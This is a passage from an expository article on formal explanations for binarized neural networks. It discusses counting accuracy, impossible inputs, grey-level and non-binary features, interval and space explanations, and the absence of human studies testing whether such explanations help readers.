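The counts are also approximate. The counter is guaranteed only to come within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, with a probability of 80%. That guarantee alone is too loose to establish a gap of 13 points. Narodytska and colleagues rely on earlier tests in which the actual error was about 4%, and report similar accuracy in their own trials. Simple random sampling would also have worked for the unrestricted case. Counting is more useful when constraints leave so few valid inputs that random sampling rarely finds one.

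A more serious problem is that some of the counted inputs may be impossible. A rule can fail on combinations of features that no person has, so the objection about unrealistic images applies to this study as much as to sufficient reasons. *Eliminating The Impossible* reports that the measured correctness of Anchor, LIME and SHAP can improve significantly when background knowledge rules out such combinations. The large gaps are therefore good evidence that Anchor's figures don't hold for all inputs, but weaker evidence about the people in the dataset.

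### Grey pixels and other features with many values

All the explanations so far concern pixels that have already been converted to black or white. With a threshold near the middle of the grey scale, two neighbouring grey levels can count as opposite colours. A change set of three pixels may then require changing each pixel by one grey level, which is barely visible, or from full black to full white. The number of flips is the same in both cases. If we weight each soft clause by the pixel's distance from the threshold, a MaxSAT solver finds the smallest total change in grey, which will tend to use the half-grey pixels along the edges of strokes.

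For sufficient reasons, the conversion to black and white is an advantage. A pixel fixed as black covers about half of the grey scale, so the reason still holds under ordinary variations in brightness. If a network takes grey levels as input, a sufficient reason may fix a pixel at level 137 and guarantee nothing for level 136. Splitting each grey level into eight bits, as the first BNNs did, keeps the inputs binary but gives strange explanations. Fixing a pixel's highest bit at 1 places it in the upper half of the scale, but fixing its lowest bit at 1 only makes its grey level an odd number, which nobody can see.

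Ji and Darwiche (2023) describe the same problem for features such as blood type in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*. A classifier judges a patient, Susan, susceptible to a disease. One sufficient reason is that she is at least 55 and has blood type A. But type B would have led to the same decision, so "at least 55, with blood type A or B" is more informative. Ji and Darwiche call this a general sufficient reason.

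The usual definition of a change set has a similar gap. Changing both Susan's weight class and her blood type can change the decision, but only some of the six ways to change both do so. A general necessary reason describes the change precisely enough that every change it allows produces a different decision. In Susan's case, the change is to a different weight class together with blood type O. A black-and-white pixel has only one other value, so the general definitions coincide with the ordinary ones.

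Kolárik and colleagues compare explanations for numerical features using a small ReLU network with three inputs between 0 and 4. For the input (1, 1, 3), we can explain the label in three ways:

- Ordinary reason: x1 = 1 and x3 = 3.
- Interval explanation: x1 is at least 1 and x3 is at least 3.
- Space explanation: x1 + x3 is at least 4.

Each explanation covers all the inputs that the one above it covers, and more. A space explanation can be any formula that guarantees the label, including one that relates several features. For black-and-white inputs, "at least 407 of these 500 pixels keep their values", which explained a single neuron better than any list of pixels did, is a space explanation. However, such formulas can become long and hard to read. One way to get intervals is to start with an ordinary reason and widen the allowed values one feature at a time. As with deletion, the order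 affects the result, and features widened earlier usually get wider intervals.

### Noise, digits and human readers

Whether minimal flips look like noise or like a new digit depends on how many it takes to change the network's label. Turning a 3 into a convincing 8 means closing two gaps, which probably takes around 20 pixels on a 28 × 28 grid. The networks measured so far need far fewer flips. On 16 × 16 test images, the two compiled networks that tell ones from twos changed their label after 4.5 and 2.6 flips on average. That is too few to redraw a 1 as a 2, so the smallest changes for these networks must look more like specks than like handwriting.

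Larger minimal change sets could look more natural, but the definition doesn't favour them. A network whose classification changed only when the digit was redrawn would give readable counterfactuals, so training for robustness may improve how these explanations look more than a better solver would. Published examples of flipped digits are illustrations, and no one seems to have measured how often people recognize them as the new digit.

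There also appears to be no published study of whether formal explanations of BNNs help people. Researchers generally use an explanation's length as a stand-in for its usefulness. *Eliminating The Impossible*, for example, defines interpretability as conciseness and says that shorter explanations are "presumably" easier to interpret. Across explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 papers, or 0.7% of the literature it searched, had tested their explanations on people. Many of those papers tested them on college students, and some didn't properly describe their participants.

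Bassan and colleagues cite three studies in which explanations that state conditions helped people predict a model's behaviour better than additive scores did. This is indirect evidence for the format, but the result may not carry over because those conditions were not proven and were not sets of several hundred pixels.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes an experiment that researchers could adapt for BNNs. Its 1,150 participants studied images and a classifier's decisions on them, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's decisions themselves. A control group saw heat maps that carried no information about the classifier, and in one analysis this group predicted worse than people who saw no explanation. A similar experiment could show one group sufficient reasons, another change sets and a third SHAP heat maps for the same BNN. It would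 test whether a proven explanation helps or confuses readers when its pixels look meaningless.
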